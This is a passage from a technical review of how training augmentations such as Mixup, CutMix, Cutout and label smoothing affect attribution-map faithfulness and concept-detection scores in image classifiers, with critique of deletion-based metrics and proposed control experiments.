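The size of the ImageNet effect depends on the attribution method, as it did for localization. Mixup trails the baseline by 7.3 points with Guided Backpropagation, 3.7 with Integrated Gradients, 1.5 with GradCAM and 0.5 with IBA, and leads by 1.1 with SmoothGrad. Leaving out Guided Backpropagation, whose maps are doubtful evidence about a network's decisions, cuts Mixup's average deficit from 2.4 points to 1.1. The CIFAR-10 result is much more robust, since Mixup trails the baseline by at least 12 points with every method.

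The vision transformer's score also fell slightly with TokenMixup, from an average of 34.30 over four attribution methods to between 31.20 and 33.51, depending on the variant. The network trained with both forms of TokenMixup scored lowest, and about three quarters of its drop came from GradCAM, whose score fell from 33.73 to 24.23. SmoothGrad's score rose slightly when either form was used on its own.

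### Cutout's high score

The preprint's scores are higher overall, so they can be compared only with each other. Mixup, CutMix and SaliencyMix again scored below the baseline, but Cutout scored above it, with 71.4 against 67.4 using GradCAM and 73.7 against 69.8 using IBA.

Won and colleagues consider this natural, because Cutout trains the network for 300 epochs on photographs with blank squares, which resemble the pictures in the test. But this explanation counts against the metric. Subtracting the random-order curve was supposed to remove the benefit of training on blank squares, so if Cutout still gains from it, the subtraction has not fully worked.

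A likely reason is that the two curves cover the image differently. Random order scatters 7-pixel holes across the whole picture. LeRF order, at least with a smooth map such as GradCAM's, removes whole stretches of background and leaves the object intact for a while. A network can cope well with one and badly with the other. The published averages fit this. Subtracting Inter-Model Deletion from LeRF gives nearly equal random-order areas on ImageNet, 18.7 for Mixup and 19.2 for CutMix, yet CutMix was far more tolerant than Mixup when Yun and colleagues blanked out large areas. The random-order curve seems to reflect little of that difference.

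Cutout's maps might also be more faithful. Repeating the test with blurred patches instead of blank ones could help check this, because blurred patches are less like the ones Cutout models are trained on. The journal version dropped Cutout, so the question remains open.

The preprint also reports an insertion test with nearly the same results, but this is not independent support because the test runs through the same images as LeRF deletion in reverse order. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the most relevant cells first. After it has restored 100 of the 1,024 cells, the picture shows only the 100 highest-scored cells, which is exactly the picture LeRF deletion produces after covering the 924 lowest-scored cells. The area under the curve should therefore be the same apart from small details such as the new random orders, and the two sets of scores never differ by more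 than 0.7 points.

### An error in the baseline's average

The journal version argues for Inter-Model Deletion by showing that raw LeRF scores follow tolerance of covering. Across the six ImageNet networks, the correlation between the LeRF and RaO areas is 0.869. However, one of the six LeRF averages is wrong. The baseline's average is published as 63.14, but its scores for the five attribution methods average 68.14. The Inter-Model Deletion score of 52.13 is unaffected, since it matches the average of its own five values.

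Replacing 63.14 with 68.14 lowers the correlation to about 0.75. With six data points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the evidence that LeRF scores track tolerance is suggestive at best. The argument from networks A and B still holds, but these six networks illustrate it less clearly than Won and colleagues thought.

Correcting the baseline's score also changes how the individual networks compare. Won and colleagues cite Mixup as a case where raw LeRF would mislead, because Mixup's 68.45 appears to be well above the baseline's 63.14. With the corrected baseline, the two are practically level. CutMix, at 65.39, is now below the baseline instead of above it, and SaliencyMix is below it too. This strengthens the case against CutMix and SaliencyMix, because their tolerance of blank areas should have raised their LeRF scores, yet they scored lower than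 the baseline even before the subtraction.

### How much room the score leaves

Another problem with subtracting the random-order area is that networks that tolerate more covering have a lower maximum score. The LeRF area cannot exceed 100, so a network with a random-order area of 16 can score at most 84 on Inter-Model Deletion, and one with a random-order area of 27 can score at most 73. These are roughly the random-order areas of the baseline and PixMix on ImageNet.

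A simple adjustment is to divide each Inter-Model Deletion score by the area above the random-order curve, which is 100 minus the RaO area. On ImageNet, this gives 0.62 for the baseline, 0.61 for Mixup, 0.57 for CutMix and 0.58 for SaliencyMix. PixMix and RecursiveMix both score 0.67, above the baseline. Before the adjustment, PixMix trailed the baseline by more than 3 points.

On CIFAR-10 the adjustment could plausibly close PixMix's gap with the baseline as well, because PixMix would need only about 12% less room than the baseline to match it. Mixup would need less than half the baseline's room, so the adjustment is less likely to explain its gap.

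Whether it is right to divide depends on why a network tolerates covering. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, studied this kind of problem in language models, and their toy examples also show what Inter-Model Deletion can and can't correct. Each toy model has four inputs, which equal 1 when visible and 0 when covered:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_1 &= 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4\\
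f_2 &= 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4\\
f_3 &= 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)\\
f_4 &= 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)
\end{aligned}$$

All four models output 1 when every input is visible. Suppose each has a perfect map, which ranks the inputs in the best possible LeRF order. For $f_1$, that order covers $x_3$, then $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$, and the score falls to 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, for an average of 0.50. Covering the inputs in random order leaves 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 on average, or 0.375 overall. Edin and colleagues report how far the score drops. The table gives the score that remains, converted from their figures, and adds the random-order calculation.

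| Toy model | LeRF, perfect map | Random order | Difference | Difference ÷ room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, relies on many inputs | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| $f_2$, relies mostly on one input | 0.650 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.44 |
| $f_3$, either input of a pair is enough | 0.675 | 0.583 | 0.092 | 0.22 |
| $f_4$, needs both inputs of a pair | 0.350 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.22 |

All four maps are perfect, so a fair measure would give them the same score. Inter-Model Deletion gives $f_4$ twice the score of $f_3$, only because $f_3$ has backups for a lost input. Dividing by the room left removes the difference.

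Subtracting the random-order score, or dividing by it, can't separate tolerance from faithfulness for $f_1$ and $f_2$, because their random-order scores are identical. $f_1$ still gets less than half the score of $f_2$ because it relies on more inputs, with its reliance spread across them.

If CutMix makes a network use the whole object, as Yun and colleagues intended, it moves the network from something like $f_2$ towards something like $f_1$, and the network's Inter-Model Deletion score falls even if its maps are as faithful as before. The wider maps of the augmented networks fit this explanation. CutMix and SaliencyMix could therefore score lower because their maps are less faithful, because their networks rely on more of the image, or both, and we can't tell which from the averages.

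Edin and colleagues propose finding the worst and best orders for each model and input, and placing the map's score between them:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}} .$$

On this scale, all four toy models with perfect maps get the best possible result. In practice, the limits vary widely. On short Yelp reviews, the largest possible average drop was about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. Normalising changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of attribution methods within one model. On one news dataset, the rankings of models before and after normalising had a correlation of only 0.25 (on Kendall's scale, where 1 means the same order), while the correlation for methods was at least 0.81 on every dataset. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising even when the models differ only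 in their random seed.

The search is hard to run on images because it needs about $B \times N^2$ runs of the model, where $N$ is the number of cells and $B$ is the number of candidate orders it keeps at each step. With $B = 5$ and the 1,024 cells of the ImageNet test, that is about 5.2 million runs per image. A coarser grid of 49 cells would need about 12,000 runs per image, which is feasible for a modest sample. But a small $B$ is not always enough. The news dataset needed $B = 1{,}000$, perhaps because the model's output changed only when several words were removed together, and the same may well be true of image patches.

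### Covering an image also adds something to it

Covering a cell removes information, but it also adds a blank square whose edges and colour may affect the network's output. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, illustrate this with two imaginary networks that tell cats from trucks. Model A recognises cats only by their pointy ears, while model B uses the whole animal. Covering the ears with a large rectangle makes model A fail because its evidence has gone. Model B may also fail, because the rectangle's straight edges look like part of a truck. An ordinary occlusion test would rate both models as fragile, although model B has lost little of the information it needs.

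To detect such effects, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett look at which wrong answers a network gives. If covering only removed information, the new errors should spread over many classes. If they pile up in one class, the covering probably contains something that the network associates with that class. Their Data Interference index is

$$\mathrm{DI} = \mathbb{E}_r\!\left[\frac{c^{\,r}_{\max}}{\sum_c c^{\,r}}\;\mathbb{E}_{r'}\!\big[c^{\,r'}_{\max}\big]\right].$$

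Here $c^{\,r}$ is the increase in wrong predictions of class $c$ in training run $r$, scaled by the number of classes, and $c_{\max}$ is the class with the largest average increase over all runs. The fraction is that class's share of the new errors. Multiplying the fraction by the class's average increase makes the index large only when the bias is both strong and consistent.

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett trained small ResNets five times with each augmentation. On CIFAR-10 with black patches, the index was 1.25 for the baseline, 0.47 for Mixup and 2.20 for CutMix. With patches cut from other photographs, it was 0.18, 0.39 and 0.08. CutMix went from the most affected of the three to the least, so the choice of patch can decide which network looks best in an occlusion test. Excluding the favoured class did not solve the problem. When they removed trucks from the dataset and retrained the networks,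 the baseline mistook covered pictures for ships instead.

Their second objection is that accuracy on covered images reflects both robustness and general ability. They compared typical CIFAR-100 images with "tail" images, which a network classifies correctly only if a particular similar example was in its training set. Accuracy was much lower on the tail images whether or not they were covered, and covering lowered accuracy at the same rate for both groups.

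Their alternative, iOcclusion, compares accuracy on training and test images before and after covering a proportion $p$ of the pixels:

$$\mathrm{iOcclusion}_p = \left|\frac{A(D^{p}_{\text{train}}) - A(D^{p}_{\text{test}})}{A(D_{\text{train}}) - A(D_{\text{test}})}\right| .$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $D$ the original images and $D^{p}$ the covered ones. The reasoning is that a robust network still recognises its training images when part of each is hidden, which keeps a clear gap between training and test accuracy, while a fragile network's accuracy falls towards chance on both, which closes the gap. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett use GradCAM to rank the pixels by importance, and for each batch they cover either the most or the least important ones with equal probability.

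To test the measure, they trained one network with FMix, a variant of CutMix that pastes irregular shapes instead of rectangles. They built a second network to mislead ordinary tests by training it with only three fixed FMix shapes, which made it tolerant of missing pixels but sensitive to edges. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the pixels covered by pieces of other images.

| Training method | Data Interference | Accuracy when covered (%) | iOcclusion |
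|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.67 | 48.0 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.98 | 58.7 | 0.57 |
| CutMix | 0.14 | 76.6 | 1.09 |
| FMix | 0.15 | 78.0 | 1.46 |
| Three fixed shapes | 0.39 | 60.8 | 1.20 |

The network with three fixed shapes ranks next to Mixup on plain accuracy but between CutMix and FMix on iOcclusion, as its training would suggest. On both measures, Mixup adds some tolerance and CutMix adds much more, which matches what Yun and colleagues found on ImageNet. A follow-up paper, *On Pitfalls of Measuring Occlusion Robustness through Data Distortion* (Marcu, 2022), recommends iOcclusion when nobody knows in advance what will block the view.

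But iOcclusion has a weakness of its own, because a network can keep a large gap by memorising its training images well enough to recognise them from fragments. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett trained networks on randomly assigned labels, which leave nothing general to learn. With half of each image covered, iOcclusion was still about three times as high for the FMix network as for the baseline (47.9 against 14.6, with a wide spread between runs). They take this as a sign that iOcclusion detects robustness even when test accuracy is at chance, but it could equally mean that the score rises with memorisation. The standard version also uses GradCAM to choose which pixels to cover, so using it to correct a faithfulness test of GradCAM would be circular.

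The cat and truck problem applies to Inter-Model Deletion. Both of its curves use constant-coloured squares, and subtracting one curve from the other would cancel the squares' effect if that effect were the same in both. It probably isn't, because scattered 7-pixel holes create far more edges than one large blank area does. A network that does worse when edges are added would have an unusually low random-order curve, and its Inter-Model Deletion score would rise for reasons unrelated to its map.

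### Retraining, filling in and covering one patch at a time

Other researchers have tried different solutions to the problem of unnatural test images. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which covers the highest-scored pixels in both the training and test images and then trains a new network on the covered training images. Because the new network was trained on covered images, a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried useful information, so a good map produces a large fall.

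However, ROAR evaluates attribution methods, and it trains a new network for each one. Using it to compare a CutMix network with a baseline would mean replacing both with networks trained on covered pictures, which might remove the difference of interest. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett likewise rule out retraining when they measure tolerance of covering, because they want to study the model itself. The shape of the covered region can also reveal the class. If a map marks a banjo's outline, covering it leaves a banjo-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise.

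ROAD (remove and debias) avoids retraining by filling the removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, plus a little noise. The filled areas look less artificial and their outlines are harder to see, which should reduce the cat and truck problem. But a network that tolerates missing detail will still get a different score from one that doesn't, so ROAD too suits comparing several maps for one network. Won and colleagues considered both tests unsuitable for their purpose.

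Whether a heat map looks useful can depend on how image patches are hidden. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven ways of drawing heat maps for a vision transformer that looks for lesions in breast MRI scans. They started by covering the patches that each map ranked as most important, so a lower area under the curve is better. When the covering was much darker than anything in the scans, GradCAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355, which would suggest the map was nearly worthless. They then removed patches from the transformer's internal calculations instead of painting over them. GradCAM's score hardly changed, at 0.336, but the random order's rose to 0.512, so the map now looked useful.

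White patches and patches set to each scan's lowest brightness gave results in between, and the ranking of the methods also changed with the covering. The study used 116 test scans and a model with only 57% accuracy, so the exact figures may not carry over to other networks. But it shows that the random-order curve, on which Inter-Model Deletion depends, can shift a great deal with the choice of covering. The remedy can't be used with ResNet-50, which has no separate patches to skip.

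Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed a test for comparing networks. It divides an image into 16 patches, blanks out one at a time, and records how much the class score falls. It then uses a rank correlation, from −1 to 1, to check whether the patches with the most attribution cause the largest falls. Because only the order counts, whether a network's scores are generally higher or lower doesn't affect the result.

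Before the test, Hesse and colleagues train every network for another 30 epochs on images, half of which have one random patch blanked out. This gives all the networks training similar to Cutout. The patch's position does not depend on the picture, so it can't reveal the class. ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy hardly changed (76.1% before and 76.9% after), but its accuracy with the most damaging patch missing rose from 41.9% to 54.0%.

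In this test, even the best general-purpose attribution method reached a correlation of only 0.25 on ResNet-50. The heat maps of an ordinary network are therefore a rather poor guide to what it uses, and the augmentation studies compare small differences between maps that may all be unreliable. Hesse and colleagues compared architectures and did not test Mixup or CutMix. Their method can also miss an input that the network uses if other inputs can replace it. In the toy model $f_3$, covering any single input changes nothing, so the test would find no important inputs. If an augmentation trains a network to rely on several parts of an object interchangeably, covering one patch at a time will miss much of what the network uses.

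Hesse and colleagues also object to testing only images that a network classifies with high confidence, because these may not represent the rest. The preprint by Won and colleagues uses this kind of filter, including an image only if all five networks give it a score above 0.6 and the object's box fills between 10% and 50% of the picture.

Their main objection to ordinary deletion tests is that the result depends on how a network's confidence behaves, and Cutout and CutMix differ sharply in this respect. Both make a network tolerant of large blank areas, but in the preprint's GradCAM results Cutout gained 4 points and CutMix lost 3.5. Cutout keeps an image's full label when a patch is removed, while CutMix divides the label between two images by area. A CutMix network may therefore become steadily less confident as the background is removed, even if its map correctly marks the background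 as unimportant.

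## Is it the mixed images or the mixed labels?

Mixup blends each training image with another one and splits the label between their classes. If only one of these changes lowers the interpretability scores, engineers could drop it and keep the other. To find out, Won and colleagues tested each change separately. They trained one network on blended images with one-hot labels and another on ordinary images with split labels, so a picture of a dog might have the label 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat even though it contains no cat.

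Together with the baseline and the full Mixup network, these make a two-by-two experiment. The table gives averages over five attribution methods. Inter-Model Deletion is the faithfulness score that compares covering an image in the order given by the attribution map with covering it in random order.

| Measure | Images | One-hot labels | Split labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-Model Deletion, ImageNet | Ordinary | 52.13 | 45.66 |
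| | Blended | 51.11 | 49.76 |
| Inter-Model Deletion, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 27.53 | 13.43 |
| | Blended | 18.95 | 12.15 |
| EnergyPG, ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.559 | 0.506 |
| | Blended | 0.534 | 0.489 |

Splitting the labels hurts interpretability more than blending the images. With ordinary images, split labels lowered the Inter-Model Deletion score by 6.5 points on ImageNet and 14.1 on CIFAR-10. With one-hot labels, blended images lowered it by 1.0 points on ImageNet and 8.6 on CIFAR-10.

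The effects of blending the images and splitting the labels are not additive, however. If they were, Mixup would score 44.6 on ImageNet and 4.9 on CIFAR-10, but it scores 49.8 and 12.2. When the images are already blended, splitting the labels lowers the score by only 1.4 points on ImageNet and 6.8 on CIFAR-10. When the labels are already split, blending the images lowers the CIFAR-10 score by 1.3 points but raises the ImageNet score by 4.1. How much harm the split labels do therefore depends on whether the images are also blended.

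Split labels lower EnergyPG by about 0.05 and blended images lower it by about 0.02, regardless of which is introduced first. But most of the total gap between Mixup and the baseline comes from Guided Backpropagation, so these averages may not represent the other four methods well.

### Soft labels without any mixing

Label smoothing, an older technique, softens labels without involving a second image. It takes a share $s$ of the label's weight and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

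$$y^{\text{smooth}}_k = (1-s)\,y_k + \frac{s}{K}.$$

With ten classes and $s = 0.1$, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. Won and colleagues trained ImageNet networks with three amounts of smoothing and found that the score fell as smoothing increased.

| Smoothing | Inter-Model Deletion, ImageNet | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 52.13 | – |
| 0.1 | 49.56 | −2.57 |
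| 0.3 | 43.94 | −8.19 |
| 0.5 | 39.45 | −12.68 |

The deletion score falls by about 2.6 points for every 0.1 of label smoothing. Because the images were not mixed, this is good evidence that soft labels alone can lower the score. Localization changed less, at least on EHR with Integrated Gradients, where the smoothed networks scored only slightly below the baseline.

Splitting labels on ordinary images is nearly the same as label smoothing. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\sum_k y_k \log p_k$, where $y_k$ is the label's share for class $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to that class. Because the label enters only as a multiplier, the average loss over many randomly split labels equals the loss on their average. Suppose the class in the picture always gets the larger share, which averages 0.75 when every mixing ratio is equally likely. The other 0.25 goes to a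 random class each time, so on average it is spread over all of them. The average label is then the same as with smoothing of 0.25. The trend in the table predicts a drop of about 6.5 points for that amount of smoothing, and the network trained with split labels on ordinary images dropped 6.47.

This may also explain why blending the images helped on ImageNet. In Mixup's training pictures, the strength of each image indicates its share of the label, so a faint cat over a clear dog has a label with a small share for the cat. The network can therefore learn to have lower confidence on blends and high confidence on clean photographs. When the labels are mixed but the images are not, nothing in the picture predicts the second class, and the network can only lower its confidence on everything, including the clean test photographs. However, blending brought no such benefit on CIFAR-10, so this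 can't be the full explanation.

### PixMix and RecursiveMix

PixMix keeps one-hot labels, so it should match the baseline if soft labels were the whole problem. On CIFAR-10, it comes closest to the baseline, and the four methods that split labels all score clearly lower. On ImageNet, PixMix scores below both the baseline and Mixup.

That ImageNet deficit is weak evidence against the label explanation, because adjusting for PixMix's unusual tolerance of covering puts it ahead of the baseline. PixMix also beats the baseline with all five attribution methods on both datasets before the random-order curve is subtracted. Its lower EnergyPG is harder to dismiss, since that score involves no covering. Altered images do seem to make attribution maps extend further outside the bounding box, even with one-hot labels.

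RecursiveMix, by contrast, splits labels and still matches the baseline on ImageNet. Its extra loss term, which rewards consistent predictions, may offset the effect of splitting the labels. Any such effect was not enough on CIFAR-10, where RecursiveMix scored 8 points below the baseline.

A comparison of Mixup and CutMix also shows that the images matter. Both ImageNet networks were trained with mixing ratios from the same distribution, so their labels were about equally soft, but CutMix scored 3.6 points lower on Inter-Model Deletion. Either pasting images does more harm than blending them, or a CutMix network reacts differently to the covered squares in the test.

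### What a soft label might change

Soft labels could lower a deletion score in two ways. They could make the attribution maps less faithful, by changing which parts of a picture the network relies on or how the attribution methods trace that reliance. Or they could change only the network's confidence in its answer, leaving the evidence it uses and the maps unchanged. The score would fall in the second case too, because deletion tests track the network's output probability.

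A network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

One-hot labels reward the network for widening the gap between the correct logit and the others without limit. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, point out that smoothing instead encourages a fixed gap that depends on the amount of smoothing. Setting the probabilities equal to the smoothed label gives the size of that gap:

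$$z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{other}} = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{K(1-s)}{s}\right).$$

For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the gap is 9.1 at $s = 0.1$, 7.8 at 0.3 and 6.9 at 0.5. At $s = 0.5$, a network that matches its target gives the correct class a probability of only about 0.5.

A small example shows how narrower gaps between logits can affect a deletion score. Suppose a network has two classes and an image has four cells. The log-odds of the correct class, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the gap between the two logits. A copy of the network with every logit halved uses the same evidence and picks the same class for every image, and a map based on its logits ranks the cells in the same order.

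| Covering order | Log-odds after each cell | Average probability, original | Average probability, copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least relevant first | 6, 4, 2, −6 | 0.716 | 0.653 |
| Random | 2, −2, −4, −6 | 0.255 | 0.292 |
| Difference | | 0.461 | 0.361 |

On the 0–100 scale, the score drops from 46 to 36 even though the map is as faithful as before. Dividing by the probability of the uncovered image hardly helps. If that image's log-odds are 7 in the original and 3.5 in the copy, the scores become 46 and 37. This happens because softmax flattens out near 1, so the original can lose a good deal of evidence before its probability falls much, while the copy's probability starts to fall at once.

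This shows only that confidence could produce a drop as large as the one Won and colleagues found, because real smoothed networks are not just rescaled baselines. Other studies have the same problem. Edin and colleagues showed that deletion scores have different limits for different models, and they found eleven papers in leading machine-learning venues, several of them about training methods, that compared models on such scores.

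### Evidence from the last layer

Soft labels change the features inside a network. Müller and colleagues took examples from three classes and projected the activations that feed the final layer onto a plane. Each class formed a broad cloud without label smoothing, but smoothing of 0.1 shrank the clouds into tight clusters at roughly equal distances from each other. They did the same with ImageNet's toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a fish. Without smoothing, the poodle pictures varied continuously in how close they lay to the fish. Smoothing almost eliminated that variation, because the smoothed label gives every wrong class the same share.

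They argued that this destroys information about which classes resemble each other. To test it, they used knowledge distillation, where a "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a "teacher". On handwritten digits, smoothing improved the teacher's error from 0.67% to 0.59% but worsened the student's from 0.74% to 0.91%. (The first teacher used dropout, another way of limiting overfitting, so smoothing wasn't the only difference.)

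Later work disputes how general the harm is. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduced the tight clusters but found that smoothing also pushes similar classes further apart, which should make them easier to distinguish. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) found that the harm appears when the teacher's probabilities are softened heavily before the student learns from them. The student's features then drift towards those of similar classes.

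The kind of soft label probably matters too. In *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that distillation increased the number of units that match a nameable concept. They attributed this to the information about similar classes that the student gets from the teacher. For a picture of a husky, a teacher's soft label may give more probability to "wolf" than to "teapot". A smoothed label gives both the same probability, and a Mixup label gives some to whichever class happened to be in the other picture. Results about smoothed or mixed labels therefore may not apply to soft labels in general.

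For Mixup, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024), in *Pushing Boundaries*, made similar plots of the last layer using a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They started from neural collapse, in which ordinary networks late in training tend to gather each class around one point and space the classes evenly. In the Mixup networks, blends of two images from the same class gathered at these points. Blends from different classes formed narrow channels along the boundary between the classes, with the most even blends near the middle. In ordinary networks, the space between classes was noisy.

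Fisher and colleagues use the channels to explain why Mixup networks are better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. An even blend lies near the boundary, where the network is less confident and also more likely to be wrong. They did not test any heat maps. But covering half the object in a photograph also weakens the evidence for its class, and may move the photograph's activations along one of these channels. If so, a Mixup network's probability for that class would fall earlier in a deletion test than a baseline's. Plotting the activations of partly covered photographs alongside those of the blends could test this.

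None of this shows whether the networks rely on different parts of a photograph. Tighter clusters could come from new features in the early layers or from the last few layers rearranging existing ones.

### How much the final layer alone can do

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, measured how much the final layer alone can affect heat maps. They took networks trained in various ways, froze everything below the final layer, and trained a new final layer twice, once with cross-entropy and once with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The two versions had identical features below the final layer, so any difference between their heat maps came from that layer.

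They scored localization by arranging pictures of different classes in a grid and measuring how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on its own picture. They computed attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Switching to binary cross-entropy raised the localization score from 52% to 92% for one ResNet-50 and from 19% to 51% for another. Scores with Integrated Gradients improved too, and binary cross-entropy did better on the deletion tests in most cases.

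They trace the problem to a property of softmax. If every logit for an image rises by the same amount $\delta$, the probabilities stay the same:

$$\frac{e^{z_c+\delta}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+\delta}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Adding the same set of weights to every class in the final layer produces this kind of shift. The cross-entropy loss is the same before and after, but an attribution method that uses the weights produces different maps. Gairola and colleagues built two final layers that give identical predictions for every image, yet the maps from the two layers scored 65.7% and 11.9%.

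These differences are far larger than those between the augmentations, but they can't be applied directly to them because the experiment varied the loss, not the softness of the labels. GradCAM, one of the five methods behind the augmentation results, also showed no consistent gain on ordinary networks. Still, the experiment shows that a drop in EnergyPG with split labels doesn't necessarily mean the network has started using the background, because the final layer might account for the drop.

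*Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) studies post-hoc calibration, which adjusts a network's output probabilities after training. Calibration also changed the heat maps and their faithfulness scores, most clearly for Meaningful Perturbation, a method that searches for the part of an image whose removal lowers the class score most. But calibration generally improved the scores, so less confident output is not always bad for a heat map. The effect may depend on whether the network was overconfident to begin with.

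### Telling the two explanations apart

The easiest check would be to match the networks' confidence and repeat the deletion test. Temperature scaling can match confidence by dividing all the logits by a number $T$ before the softmax, which leaves the features and the predicted class unchanged. (The copy in the four-cell example is the original at $T = 2$.) In Müller and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a network trained with one-hot labels had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.071. A temperature of 1.4 reduced the error to 0.022, and training with label smoothing of 0.1 instead reduced it to 0.035. So networks can reach a similar level of calibration with or without soft labels.

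If the baseline's Inter-Model Deletion score fell to Mixup's level once the two models' confidence was matched, the published gap would come mostly from the output probabilities. If the gap stayed, the case that Mixup makes the maps less faithful would be much stronger. The maps should stay fixed during this test, because changing the temperature can alter some of them. IBA, for example, balances hiding information against preserving the prediction, and softer probabilities could shift that balance.

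Another way is to score the test on logits instead of probabilities. The correct class's logit isn't enough by itself because of the arbitrary shifts that Gairola and colleagues describe, but those shifts don't affect log-odds. In the four-cell example, the two covering orders differ by an average of 4 in log-odds for the original and 2 for the copy. Dividing by the full range, from the uncovered image to the blank one, gives $4/13$ and $2/6.5$. Both are about 0.31, and equally faithful maps should get equal scores.

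Retraining the final layers would test whether Mixup's low EnergyPG comes from the final layer or from the features beneath it. A researcher could freeze the Mixup network below its final layer and train a new final layer on clean photographs with one-hot labels, then give the baseline a new final layer trained with split labels. If the Mixup network's score rises and the baseline's falls, the original low score is little evidence about the features. If the Mixup network still scores low and the baseline does not, Mixup training has changed the layers below the final one.

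Until someone runs these tests, the two-by-two experiment is best read as showing that soft labels lower the *scores*. The confidence explanation seems more likely for much of the deletion result. A network trained on ordinary images with split labels has no second object to detect and gains nothing from using the background, yet it scored lowest of the four on ImageNet.

### Two proposed remedies

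One remedy is to mix the images but keep the labels one-hot. On ImageNet, this closes more than half of the gap in deletion score between ordinary Mixup (49.76) and the baseline (52.13), reaching 51.11. On CIFAR-10, it closes less than half of the gap, reaching 18.95 compared with 12.15 for ordinary Mixup and 27.53 for the baseline. This remedy gives up Mixup's graded labels, so anyone who adopts it would need to recheck accuracy and calibration.

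Won and colleagues also tried to repair trained networks by fine-tuning them for ten epochs with an objective based on the deletion test. On CIFAR-10, Mixup's score rose from 12.15 to 18.27 and CutMix's from 15.69 to 19.14, which closed about 40% of Mixup's gap to the baseline and 29% of CutMix's. The repaired Mixup network scored slightly below the one trained on blended images with one-hot labels from the start.

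The gain shows that ten epochs can raise the score, but it is much weaker evidence that the maps became more faithful, because the training rewarded the score directly. The loss works on output probabilities, so a network could lower it by becoming more confident, without its maps becoming more faithful. In the four-cell example, going from the copy back to the original adds 10 points, more than either network gained, without changing the map. The networks might also have learned to cope with blank squares, which may be how Cutout got its high score.

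A convincing test would add a control group fine-tuned for ten epochs with the ordinary loss, and would judge both groups on a measure that was not part of the training objective. Blurred patches or matched log-odds could be used to test faithfulness. To test usefulness to people, researchers could follow Bhusal and Alam (2026). In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, they combined adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, with smoothing of its internal feature maps, and then asked 65 people about the resulting heat maps. The participants found them more sufficient as explanations and more trustworthy. The networks had not been trained to win people's approval, but people can trust a map that is wrong about the network, so a faithfulness test would still be needed.

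## Do the units respond to recognisable concepts?

The concept test works on single units inside the network and uses neither the class scores nor an attribution map, so it avoids the problem of soft labels and confidence. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, and Won and colleagues applied it to the five ResNet-50 networks in their preprint.

A unit here is one channel of a convolutional layer. In the last layer of ResNet-50, its output is one of the 7-by-7 grids that GradCAM combines. The preprint's procedure has four steps:

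1. Run the images through the network and find the threshold that only 1% of the unit's activations exceed.
2. Scale each grid up to the size of the image and keep the area above the threshold. This gives a mask $M_k$ for unit $k$.
3. Compare that mask with a mask $L_c$ of every pixel that shows concept $c$, such as "wheel".
4. Call the unit a detector of the concept if the overlap is greater than 0.04.

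The overlap is again the intersection over union, this time added up over all the images $x$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|} .$$

Suppose a unit's strongest activations cover 390 pixels, wheels cover 1,200, and 90 pixels are in both areas. The union is 390 + 1,200 − 90 = 1,500 pixels, so the overlap is 90/1,500 = 0.06 and the unit counts as a wheel detector.

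Outlining concepts by hand would take a long time, so Won and colleagues got their concept masks from UPerNet, a network trained on ADE20K, a dataset of annotated scenes, to label each region of a picture. They sorted the concepts into objects, parts, materials and colours, and counted how many had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer.

### The counts in the preprint

All four augmented networks detected fewer unique concepts than the baseline. Cutout and Mixup gained only colour detectors. CutMix gained object detectors but lost detectors in the other three categories, and SaliencyMix had the fewest in every category.

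SaliencyMix's result surprised Won and colleagues because it was the most accurate of the five networks, and more accurate networks usually have more object detectors. They suggest that combining images may make units that detect a single concept less likely to form. That can't be the whole explanation, because Cutout also reduced the number of object detectors even though it doesn't combine images.

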